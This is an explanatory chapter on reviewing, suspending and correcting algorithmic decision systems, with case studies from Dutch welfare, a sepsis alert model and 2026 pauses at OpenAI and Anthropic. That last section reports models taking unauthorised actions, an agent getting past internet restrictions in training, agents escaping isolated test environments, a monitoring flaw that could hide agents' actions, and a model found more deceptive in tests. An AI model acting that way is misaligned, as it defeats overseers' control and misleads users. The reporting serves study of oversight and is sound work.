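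Both harms in this example are missed deteriorations, so they are easy to compare. The benefits agency has to weigh an honest applicant's three-week wait against public money lost to false statements, and no dataset shows how much each should count. People can decide this in advance, but they are then only making the judgement earlier, when they set the threshold for the automatic rule. They will have to judge again if, say, a rise in rents makes a three-week wait more dangerous.

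Safety is the hardest condition to meet. In the earlier ward team example, automatic refitting would cancel the visits that kept flagged patients from deteriorating. A refit can also hide the evidence of a fault. If late laboratory results raised the ratio to 1.3, a refit would bring it back to about 1, and nobody would look for the cause.

Automatic correction is still reasonable when people have already made the relevant judgement and the correction is easy to undo. The hospital's software could switch to a backup data feed when laboratory results stop arriving. A company could have a program compare its chatbot's live prompt with the approved copy every minute and restore the approved copy if they differ. If xAI's account of the incident is right, this would have replaced Grok's unauthorised prompt in May 2025 within minutes. The program would only have had to compare the text, not evaluate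 claims about South African politics. A vendor could let software adjust a score's estimates by up to 5% once a quarter, within limits the vendor has tested. Somebody should still read the record of these corrections, because four small adjustments in the same direction suggest that they are masking a fault.

### Effective challenge

When a bank's model departs meaningfully from expectations, the bank generally considers whether to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop it, according to the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued on 17 April 2026. The guidance says the people making this judgement should have the expertise, independence and standing to bring about a change, and it calls their critical review "effective challenge".

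Many reviewers lack expertise, independence or authority. The vendor's data scientist understands the deterioration score best, but she built it and her employer sells it. A university statistician has the expertise and independence, but the hospital can ignore his report. The hospital's head of patient safety can stop the score's use immediately and has no stake in its sales, but she may not know what a calibration slope of 0.71 means. The three could work as a panel if the head of patient safety had to either act on the statistician's findings or explain in writing why not.

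The guidance leaves banks free to organise model reviews and treats the rigour of a review as more important than where the reviewers sit in the organisation, but it warns about conflicts of interest between the people who develop models and those who validate them. A bank that buys a model may never see its code or data, but the Federal Reserve still considers checking the model's results against real outcomes part of sound practice.

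SR 26-2 replaced both SR 11-7, the guidance that US banks had followed since 2011, and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is not enforceable in itself, and regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

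The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The regulators call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to govern them through its own risk management. If a bank used a conventional credit score and a language model that summarised each applicant's file, the guidance would cover the score but not the summary, even though an error in either could lead the bank to refuse credit.

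A reviewer with all three qualities still needs a standard. SR 26-2 defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, so a reviewer who followed it closely would look for loans that were not repaid. She might pay less attention to creditworthy people the bank had turned away, unless discrimination law or the bank's own policy required her to consider them.

### Five candidates for the job

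| Candidate | Information | Incentive | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model, its training data and its updates; may not see what happens to people afterwards | A finding of fault costs money and reputation | Can change the model, but not the customer's procedures |
| Agency that uses the system | Has outcomes, complaints and staff experience; may have no access to the model | Wants savings and wants to avoid a scandal | Can change settings or stop using the system; a contract may forbid other repairs |
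| Regulator | Can demand records, if it knows what to ask for | Has no product to defend, but has many systems to watch | Can order changes or impose fines, often after years |
| Court | Sees what the parties produce in one case | Independent of both sides | Can bind the agency, usually on points of law |
| Affected people | Know their own circumstances and which facts the agency got wrong; rarely see their score or anyone else's | Have the strongest reason to find errors, and also want a favourable decision | Can complain, sue or advise |

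An agency may know very little about a system it runs. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) describes a study in which researchers requested records on six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 US states. Only one jurisdiction supplied the algorithm and details of how it was developed. Most had no record of what problem the model was supposed to address or how anyone would measure success.

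Courts can have the same difficulty. In *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, a defendant challenged a judge's use of COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in his sentencing. Mulligan and Bamberger note that no court that heard the case, including the state's highest, could determine how the software used gender. The US government's lawyer conceded that using gender in such scores raised a serious constitutional question, but he advised the Supreme Court not to take the case because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. The Court declined to hear it.

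No candidate in the table is strong in all three columns, so a good verdict usually depends on one party sharing its evidence with another that has authority. For example, the benefits agency could give its regulator each month's flags and outcomes by district, and give applicants the reason for each flag so that they can point out errors.

### Settings as policy choices

Mulligan and Bamberger object to leaving these judgements to technical staff and vendors. A public agency that chooses what its model should predict, or how many false alarms to accept for each fraud it catches, is making policy. If officials wrote that choice into a regulation, US administrative law would normally require them to give reasons, consult experts and hear from the public. When they buy it as part of a software system, procurement rules apply instead. Those rules protect fair bidding and low prices, and generally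 only a losing bidder can challenge the result.

A learning system makes this worse, because the policy can shift as the system adapts. Mulligan and Bamberger therefore want public reasoning about the choices built into a system, and software that shows people those choices and lets them object for as long as it is in use. A stricter version of their argument would require a public procedure every time a consequential setting changes. When the benefits agency lowers its threshold from 50% to 30%, more honest applicants have to wait, just as they would if the agency had published the change as a rule.

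One objection is that requiring consultation would slow urgent repairs. Suppose a faulty data feed makes the agency's model flag 300 honest applicants a week, and raising the threshold would spare most of them until engineers repair the feed. If the agency had to consult for 12 weeks first, 3,600 applicants would be delayed in the meantime. The agency might also stop making small improvements if each one required a hearing.

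The reply is convincing for a repair that returns the system to a standard the public has already had a chance to discuss, but much weaker for a change that alters the standard or shifts errors from one group to another. An agency could consult the public once on a permitted range for the threshold and on the largest share of honest applicants it may delay. Officials could then move the threshold within that range on the same day. In an emergency they could go outside it, but the change would lapse after 60 days unless the agency had justified it publicly. People will still disagree about which changes shift errors between groups, and the agency needs data on outcomes for each group to find out.

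### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch officials used a self-learning model to help choose which benefit applications to check. The tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). A missing signature or a late payment could require a family to repay a large sum at once. Some families lost their homes, and the affair brought down the government in 2021.

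The model was one part of this. Toeslagen, the benefits service, used it every month from April 2013 to November 2019 for childcare and housing benefits. The Ministerie van Financiën's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), explains how it worked. Staff gave the model examples of correct and incorrect applications, along with indicators such as income, number of children and distance to the childcare centre. The model learned which indicators distinguished the two groups and gave every new or changed application a score from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.05. Caseworkers then checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for.

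Toeslagen kept adding training examples, including applications that the model had selected and caseworkers had then checked. Each update changed the weights of the indicators, and some indicators dropped out. The service also added some randomly chosen applications, which would have helped to show what the model was missing. But the model could still learn from a caseworker's mistake. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledges that the service wrongly cut benefits when it failed to record documents properly. If such a case was then added to the training examples as an incorrect application, the model would have learned to select similar people.

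One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. Staff had included it partly because of a recent fraud involving Bulgarians and partly because they had found more errors in applications from people without Dutch nationality. Over the years the model received more examples of correct applications from these applicants, and the indicator lost most of its influence. Toeslagen removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the housing model after April 2019 because it predicted little.

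The model had corrected itself by the standard of prediction, but the Dutch data protection authority applied a different standard. In July 2020 it found that the use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, because the service could have used less intrusive means. An alarm for falling accuracy could not have detected this. If nationality had predicted errors better, the model would have kept using it.

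| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The deputy national ombudsman questions the nationality indicator. After an explanation from Toeslagen, he concludes that the rules are not discriminatory in design but could be in effect |
| April 2017 | The data protection authority receives a tip that Toeslagen may be processing applicants' dual nationality |
| 2018 | Toeslagen makes a start on evaluating the model's purpose and overall results |
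| Late 2019 | Toeslagen examines the results properly for the first time, for an outside advisory committee. It stops running the model because it needs the staff for a backlog of objections and complaints |
| July 2020 | The authority publishes its findings. Toeslagen's managers formally end the model's use because it does not meet data protection rules |
| March 2021 | The managers approve the model's data protection assessment, eight months after ending its use |
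| December 2021 | The authority imposes a fine |

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the data protection authority, had the power to act but took more than three years to get from a tip to a finding, according to the dates in its decision. The deputy ombudsman had identified the right question in the model's first year. To answer it, he would have needed to compare the people the model selected with everyone who received the benefit, and Toeslagen held those data.

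Officials finally compared the people selected for a check on childcare benefit with all recipients, using data for 2015 to 2019. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* reports that 21% of those selected did not have Dutch nationality, compared with 4% of all recipients. Selected applicants earned €14,948 a year on average, compared with €38,485 for all recipients, and 23% had a partner, compared with 86%. The officials point out that people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments, which explains part of the gap. The Ministerie van Financiën accepts that bias may explain some of it too.

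Toeslagen had already evaluated the model, but only for technical performance, case handling and yield. By those measures it probably looked successful, since 60% to 70% of checks ended with a benefit reduced or stopped. According to Amnesty International, the tax authorities had an incentive to read the figures that way because they had to recover enough money to cover the cost of fighting fraud. But that high rate is poor evidence that the model found wrongdoing, because a family could lose its benefit over a small error.

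A later official study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), examined whether caseworkers had treated the model's selections more harshly than others. Staff compared 1,200 such applications with 1,200 from other checks, and two outside professors reviewed the method. The comparison showed no sign of harsher treatment, although the comparison group for housing benefit was unsuitable. Treatment was often strict in both groups, however. In the childcare sample, 221 applicants selected by the model had not fully answered a request for documents, and the service sent reminders to only 71 of them. In the comparison group, it sent reminders to 14 out of 197.

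That study deliberately left open whether the model had selected the right people, so it does not show that the model was harmless. The model could do harm simply by sending some groups into a strict process more often than others. The study does help show how large a part the model played in the wider affair. The model selected just over 80,000 people for the two benefits, and the government has recognised about 5,500 of them as victims. Most victims must have come to the authorities' attention in other ways.

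Amnesty International wants to ban self-learning algorithms from public decisions that have legal effects or a major impact on people. A fixed model with the same nationality indicator would have been just as unlawful. But the continual changes did make the model harder to judge afterwards, because its weights and cut-offs had shifted so often that the officials could not work out how much any single indicator had contributed to people's scores. They could also no longer retrieve the indicator values for 2014. In its annual report for 2023, the data protection authority said that "very little has changed" in government since the affair, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

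### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes hopes that the model would lead to fewer investigations, with more of them justified, and save €2.4 million a year. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics of an application, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model that lets people trace a score back to each characteristic.

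Amsterdam chose its standard of fairness before it tested its welfare fraud algorithm. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an account of an outside audit, explains that the city wanted wrongful investigations to fall equally on each group, so it measured the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. The choice mattered because standards of fairness can conflict. The first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of those with it, so it looked biased against non-Dutch applicants. But 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33% of the flags on the others, so by that measure it looked biased against Dutch applicants.

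To test this version, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its existing process, which agencies rarely do, and found that caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

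The data team then reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had deserved an investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western nationality. It did the reverse among applications that had not deserved one. The retrained model wrongly flagged nearly the same share of both groups, and the city decided to try it on real applicants.

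Several reviewers, including the city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, had approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included welfare recipients, had not. Its objections led the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 the Participation Council asked the city to end the experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. The Participation Council was judging whether the city should use such a model at all, which lower error rates could not have settled. The elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month the city had planned to start it.

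The model processed nearly 1,600 applications in the mid-2023 pilot. It flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the excess of flags was easy to fix. More than half of the applications in the training data had deserved an investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants. If 7% was the true share and nothing else differed, an application scoring at the model's threshold of 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. A higher threshold would have reduced the flags but not explained why the bias had reversed.

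Chance may have contributed to the gap. To illustrate with invented figures, if half of the applicants in the pilot were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men, a rate 22% higher would mean about 98 of 800 women. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The verdict therefore depended on which side had the burden of proof. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and his colleagues wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician in charge of social affairs, required proof that the model was not discriminating and stopped the pilot in November 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city abandoned the project in autumn 2024.

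In Amsterdam, unlike in the Toeslagen case, the city had collected the evidence it needed before the model had processed many real cases, and someone with authority acted on it within months. The city also let outside journalists test its conclusions. Data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to city staff, who ran them and returned the totals. This required some trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce all of its own earlier results. But the journalists found a bias against applicants with children, which the city had not looked for and the reweighting had made worse.

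The decision to stop also had a drawback, because it sent applicants back to screening by caseworkers, which the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, much like the model in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the Pulitzer Center that going back to caseworkers was also a decision. The city promised a report on bias among caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Groot Wassink could reasonably refuse to add a doubtful model to a doubtful process, but he judged the model without also judging the caseworkers' screening.

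The public record is also out of date. In September 2025, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, still stated that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, which had been true in the test before the pilot.

### Oversight without time, information or power

In both Dutch systems, caseworkers made every decision on a benefit, and the models only chose whom they would look at. Rules for automated systems often rely on a human decision-maker to catch the system's mistakes, but the evidence suggests that this does little if the person lacks time, information or power.

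People without enough time approve what they have not read, like the benefits reviewer whose caseload tripled. They can also come to trust the output too much, which researchers call automation bias. Amsterdam tried to prevent this with training and written instructions, and the Algorithm Register describes three steps at which different employees could disagree with Smart Check. These steps protected some applicants from a wrong flag. They also produced the evidence against the model, because each rejected flag counted as an error.

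Toeslagen's caseworkers saw neither the risk score nor the reason for a selection. This had an advantage, since a caseworker who knows that a file scored 0.95 may keep looking until she finds something wrong. But it also meant that caseworkers could not judge the model. Suppose a caseworker checked 30 childcare files. On average, about six would come from people without Dutch nationality, compared with about one among 30 recipients chosen at random. She could notice the excess only if she knew the figure for all recipients, and even then she could correct a file but not the model. Toeslagen later tested a replacement on 500 housing benefit applications. In that test, caseworkers knew why the system had selected each application and told the applicant the reason.

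More information does not always help reviewers correct a system. The doctors who reviewed the health score that predicted cost had their patients' records, yet they corrected little of its bias. Each doctor saw individual patients, and the fault was visible only when comparing thousands of them.

An institution can make such a reviewer more useful by separating the job of correcting individual decisions from the job of judging the model. Caseworkers can correct decisions if they have the time and the applicant's side of the story. Judging the model requires someone who receives their corrections, sees a random sample of the cases the model passed over, and can have the model changed. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* recommends a regular exchange between data specialists and caseworkers, random samples or control groups, and a fixed place for citizens' complaints in every evaluation.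 If the benefits agency did this, a caseworker who noticed that the model kept flagging people without a fixed address would know whom to tell, and that person would have the figures to check whether she was right.

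## Suspension: whether to keep the system running during the inquiry

Inquiries like the Dutch ones can take months or years, and an institution must decide whether to keep using the system in the meantime. Suspension means stopping or limiting a system before anyone has decided whether it is at fault. An official may suspend a system even while believing that it is probably sound.

### A threshold for stopping

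In the hypothetical hospital, the ward team prevents 60 deteriorations a month, or about 14 a week, when the score is sound. If the hospital switched the score off and nurses used a paper checklist of vital signs instead, the team would prevent 12 a week. A seriously faulty score would send the team to the wrong patients, and they would prevent only 4. On these invented figures, switching off a sound score would lead to 14 − 12 = 2 more deteriorations a week, and running a faulty one instead of using the checklist would lead to 12 − 4 = 8 more.

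Call the first cost B, for the benefit lost, and the second H, for the harm done. If p is the probability that the score is faulty, the expected weekly costs are:

keep running: p × H

stop: (1 − p) × B

Stopping is cheaper when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which is the same as

p > B / (B + H)

With B = 2 and H = 8, the threshold is 20%. In the earlier example, an alarm set at two standard deviations was genuine about 30% of the time. After such an alarm, the expected harm from running the score is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 deteriorations a week, and the expected harm from stopping it is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. The hospital should therefore switch to the checklist while it investigates, even though the score is probably sound. It would rarely have to do this, since that alarm goes off about once every 16 months.

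The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from running a faulty score to the harm from stopping a sound one. If the two harms are equal, the hospital should stop using the score when the probability that it is faulty reaches 50%. If running a faulty score does nine times as much harm as stopping a sound one, the hospital should stop at 10%.

The hospital should require a probability much higher than 20% before it withdraws the score permanently. An inquiry can change that probability, and a hospital that withdraws the score at once gives up the chance to use the result. If the hospital could never learn anything more, the threshold would still be 20%, because a longer period would increase the harm from either mistake in the same proportion. Suspending a sound score for four weeks means going without it in 8 deteriorations, while withdrawing it means going without it in 104 a year.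 Withdrawal also means buying a replacement, ending a contract and blaming a developer who may have done nothing wrong.

The hospital can use the same threshold to decide when to restart the score. Suppose it has a test that a faulty score fails 80% of the time and a sound one fails 10% of the time. If the score passes, the probability that it is faulty drops from 30% to about 9%, and the hospital can switch it back on without proof that it is sound. If it fails, the probability rises to about 77% and the score stays off.

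Stopping and restarting the system is also disruptive. If confusion during the switch to the checklist and back leads to three missed deteriorations, a suspension that prevents one a week is worthwhile only if the inquiry will take more than three weeks.

### Fallbacks, unequal costs and lasting harm

If the hospital had no checklist, stopping the score would mean no visits. Even the faulty score prevents 4 deteriorations a week, so in that case the hospital should keep running it while engineers look for a repair, even if staff are certain of the fault. An institution therefore needs a fallback before the alarm goes off, and its staff need to stay in practice with it. The fallback also needs testing like any other system, as the bias in Amsterdam's caseworker screening showed.

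The formula adds up losses borne by different people. If the benefits agency stops its fraud model, the treasury loses some money to false statements. If it keeps a faulty model running, honest applicants wait for emergency payments. An agency that counts only its own budget will put H close to zero and never suspend anything. A hospital manager may have the opposite bias, because colleagues will blame her for a death after an ignored alarm but may never notice the patients the checklist missed. Both institutions can reduce these biases by writing down B and H, and who bears each, before any alarm occurs.

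Some harm is also harder to undo. The agency can pay an applicant three weeks late, but it cannot give back the home she lost while she waited. It may recover at least part of a payment to someone who lied. If the hospital in the earlier example gave each deterioration under a faulty score double weight because some patients die, H would rise to 16 and the threshold would fall to 11%.

An institution can often limit a system without stopping it completely. The benefits agency could pay everyone on time and keep the model scoring in the background to continue gathering evidence. It could also suspend only the function in doubt, such as drafting refusals. A narrow suspension lowers B, so the institution can justify acting on weaker suspicion.

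### Michigan's sepsis alerts

The University of Michigan's hospital faced this decision in spring 2020 with the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial score that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses reported getting too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues later checked the nurses' impression against data from Michigan and three other health systems. They applied the same alert threshold everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

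| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts a day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The number of patients had fallen by 35%, yet alerts had risen by 43%. If the share of patients with an alert had stayed the same, there would have been about 620 alerts a day. Two weeks later there were 1,504 a day. The increase was most consistent in larger hospitals.

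The nurses were right about the number of alerts, but that number did not show that the model was wrong. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have needed an alert. The model may also have become less accurate because COVID-19 patients differed from earlier ones, but Wong and colleagues did not test its accuracy. They point out that even correct alerts can disrupt a ward without enough staff, and that hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis. An alert is useful only if someone has time to act on it, so B had fallen, and Michigan had a reason to stop the alerts even if the model was not at fault.

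Stronger evidence about accuracy came in 2021, from an external validation that used Michigan's records from December 2018 to October 2019. NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute, reports that 2,552 of 38,455 hospitalizations involved sepsis and that the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. The model still sent alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations. Only 843 of the about 6,900 hospitalizations with an alert therefore involved sepsis, which agrees with the 12% chance of sepsis after an alert reported in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

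The model's AUROC was 0.63, while its vendor, Epic Systems, had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Part of the gap comes from the definition of sepsis. Epic had defined it by the treatment patients received, so the model learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. The researchers used a definition closer to that of US public health authorities and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Patients whose sepsis the model caught and a clinician missed made up 7% of the total, according to figures in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

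These records end before the pandemic, so COVID-19 cannot explain the poor results. In hindsight, a fault in April 2020 was more likely than the alert counts alone suggested, and the hospital gave up less by pausing the alerts. That makes the pause look better but doesn't show whether patients benefited. Wong and colleagues do not report what, if anything, replaced the alerts, and nobody can calculate B without knowing that.

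B could be large for a sound system. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies that compared deaths, and found that the risk of death was about 19% lower in emergency departments that used sepsis alerts. The studies covered many different systems and the result is an association, so it is a poor estimate of what Michigan lost. But it does mean a hospital shouldn't assume that switching off such alerts is harmless.

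A later version of the model seems to rank patients better but still produces many false alarms. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one at the chosen threshold. A hospital might accept that ratio in an ordinary month, when it has spare nurses, and reasonably refuse it during a surge.

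### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

AI companies faced a related decision in 2026, when models being tested or trained took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. The decision was mostly about whether to continue training and testing new models, so most customers kept the service they had. OpenAI gives its account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic gives its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's incident report on its second pause.

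| Pause | What prompted it | What stopped | Condition for resuming | What resumed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | Unauthorised access to another company's systems, and signs that a coming model, Astra, had dangerous hacking ability | Research use of advanced models that could run code or reach the internet; reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned training run | Stronger isolation and monitoring, and better evidence that models behave as intended | Smaller-scale training after two weeks; the largest run on 28 August |
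| Anthropic, summer | Three cases of unauthorised access during outside evaluations | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and, briefly, internal ones; higher-risk reinforcement learning | New monitoring and isolation; a set of safety practices for outside testers | Evaluations and most training by 31 August; some high-risk training still paused |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training got past internet restrictions | That training run, then all other training, evaluation and tool use with the most capable models | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and further attempts to break the defences | Training, on 1 October |

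News reports differ on what triggered the September pause. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) connects it with incidents on government websites that OpenAI had disclosed hours earlier. OpenAI's incident report attributes the pause to the training run, and is the better source for the company's reasons.

In all three cases the company itself decided to stop. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the White House in August that it would delay Astra, and that a White House official described the delay as voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic judged the need for a pause differently. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports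 that Anthropic said in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its report. Anthropic disclosed its narrower pauses at the end of the month.

OpenAI also adopted a rule for suspending a single run. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If "conclusively" means with 99% certainty, they must pause when there is more than a 1% chance of a real breach. By the formula above, this is justified if missing a breach is at least 99 times as harmful as an unnecessary interruption, which is plausible when the interruption affects one training run for an hour.

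In September the rule failed to stop the run automatically. Staff were confused about whether it should have stopped, and someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. A drill might have revealed the problem. Staff need to know who can stop a run, have the authority to do so even when the run is expensive, and practise with the actual switch.

In April, Anthropic froze changes to its models' training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments, and reinstated each flagged one only after repairing it. But it later found that human reviewers had dismissed some genuine flags as false positives, so faulty environments stayed in training too long. Strict conditions for restarting a system are of little use if reviewers wrongly dismiss the alarms that should suspend it.

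Outsiders could check very little of this before work resumed. OpenAI set its own conditions and judged whether it had met them. For the September pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws and escaped from their isolated environments. OpenAI says it repaired the flaws. These results are meaningful evidence that the test was serious, but the company did not announce the 1 October restart until 23 October.

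A day before that announcement, the outside safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Anthropic planned to have METR independently review Anthropic's own incidents. Such a review can establish what went wrong, but it would come after most of the paused work had restarted.

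OpenAI had already tested GPT-6.1 Astra against its standard when it decided on 28 September to shelve the model, which was due for release in October, so the decision was closer to a verdict than to a suspension during an inquiry. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* makes clear that it was not the model behind the September pause. Users kept the earlier GPT-6 Astra, so they lost nothing they already had. However, Jain's reported remarks include no measurement that outsiders could use to tell whether a revised model met the standard.

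### What regulators can stop

Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act gives the institution that uses a high-risk system the first duty to suspend it. If the institution has reason to consider that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities, whether or not it has proved a fault.

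National authorities have a slower procedure under Article 79. If an authority has sufficient reason to suspect such a risk, it evaluates the system. If it finds that the system does not comply with the Act, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. Only if the company fails to take adequate action does the authority impose "provisional" restrictions in its own country, to which other member states and the Commission can object within three months. Although these restrictions are called provisional, the authority imposes them after it has found a violation.

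For general-purpose models, Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that does not comply. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. No European authority appears to have used any of these powers against an AI system.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access, including that of its own foreign staff, to the AI models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic understood that the concern was a way around the models' safeguards, but the government's letter gave no specific details, according to the company's statement, quoted in Willison (2026).

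The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users could still fall back on its other models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). A narrower order would have required a technical way to apply it. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models.

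### Punishment without proof

A provider whose system is suspended can fairly object that it is being punished without proof. If an institution suspends systems whenever the probability of a fault reaches 20%, four out of five systems exactly at that threshold have no fault. Their providers may still lose customers, because outsiders often see a suspension as an admission of guilt. The objection is strongest when a provider does not know what it has to disprove, as Anthropic said of the June order.

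A time limit and a stated condition for restart address much of this. The hospital could suspend its score for four weeks, so that a mistake would affect at most 8 deteriorations. It could also announce that it will switch the score back on once laboratory results arrive on time for 98% of patients in a sample. The vendor would then know what to repair, and anyone with the records could check whether it had done so. The hospital would have to give new reasons to extend the suspension.

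If a suspension lapsed automatically after four weeks, a vendor that expected to fail the test could withhold its data until then. The four weeks should therefore exclude any time the hospital spends waiting for records that the vendor controls. But the limit would have no effect if the hospital could renew the suspension just by saying that the inquiry was unfinished.

Even a short suspension with clear conditions can cost a blameless provider money. The hospital can reduce that loss by paying the licence fee during the suspension and saying publicly that it has made no finding. Doing so also makes the vendor less likely to hide the next fault. But keeping a doubtful system in use can also harm people without proof that they did anything wrong. If the benefits agency keeps its model running through a six-month inquiry and the model turns out to be faulty, the honest applicants it sent to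 investigators will have had to wait for their money.

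## Correction: recalibrating, retraining, rolling back and withdrawing

Once an inquiry finds a fault, the institution has to repair the system or stop using it. Repairs range from changing a single number to building a new model. A small repair is usually quicker to test and easier to undo, but it has to fix the faulty part. If the hypothetical hospital's laboratory results arrive late, for example, engineers should repair the data feed and leave the model alone.

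When the fault lies in the system itself, the hospital has seven main remedies, listed here roughly in order of how much they change.

| Remedy | What it changes | Faults it can repair | Faults it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a threshold | Who gets flagged | Too many or too few flags | Wrong estimates |
| Recalibrate the outputs | Every estimate, by one formula | Estimates that are too high or too low across the board | Patients ranked in the wrong order |
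| Refit the model | How much each existing input counts | Inputs that now matter more or less than before | A missing input or a wrong target |
| Retrain on new data or a new target | What the model learns from, or what it predicts | Unrepresentative training data; a score that predicts cost instead of illness | Objections to having such a model at all |
| Roll back | The version or configuration in use | A fault that an update introduced | Drift, because conditions do not go back with the software |
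| Narrow the use | Which people, places or hours the system covers | A fault confined to a group that staff can identify | Faults among everyone else |
| Withdraw | Whether anyone uses the system | Harm that no repair can remove | Faults in whatever replaces it |

A rollback can be small or large. Restoring yesterday's prompt takes minutes, while returning to last year's model discards every improvement made since. The old version also has to work with today's data. If the laboratory now reports a kidney test in different units, last year's score would process every result as if it were in the old units.

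Retraining can replace one fault with another, as may have happened when Amsterdam reweighted its training data.

### Recalibrating the hospital score

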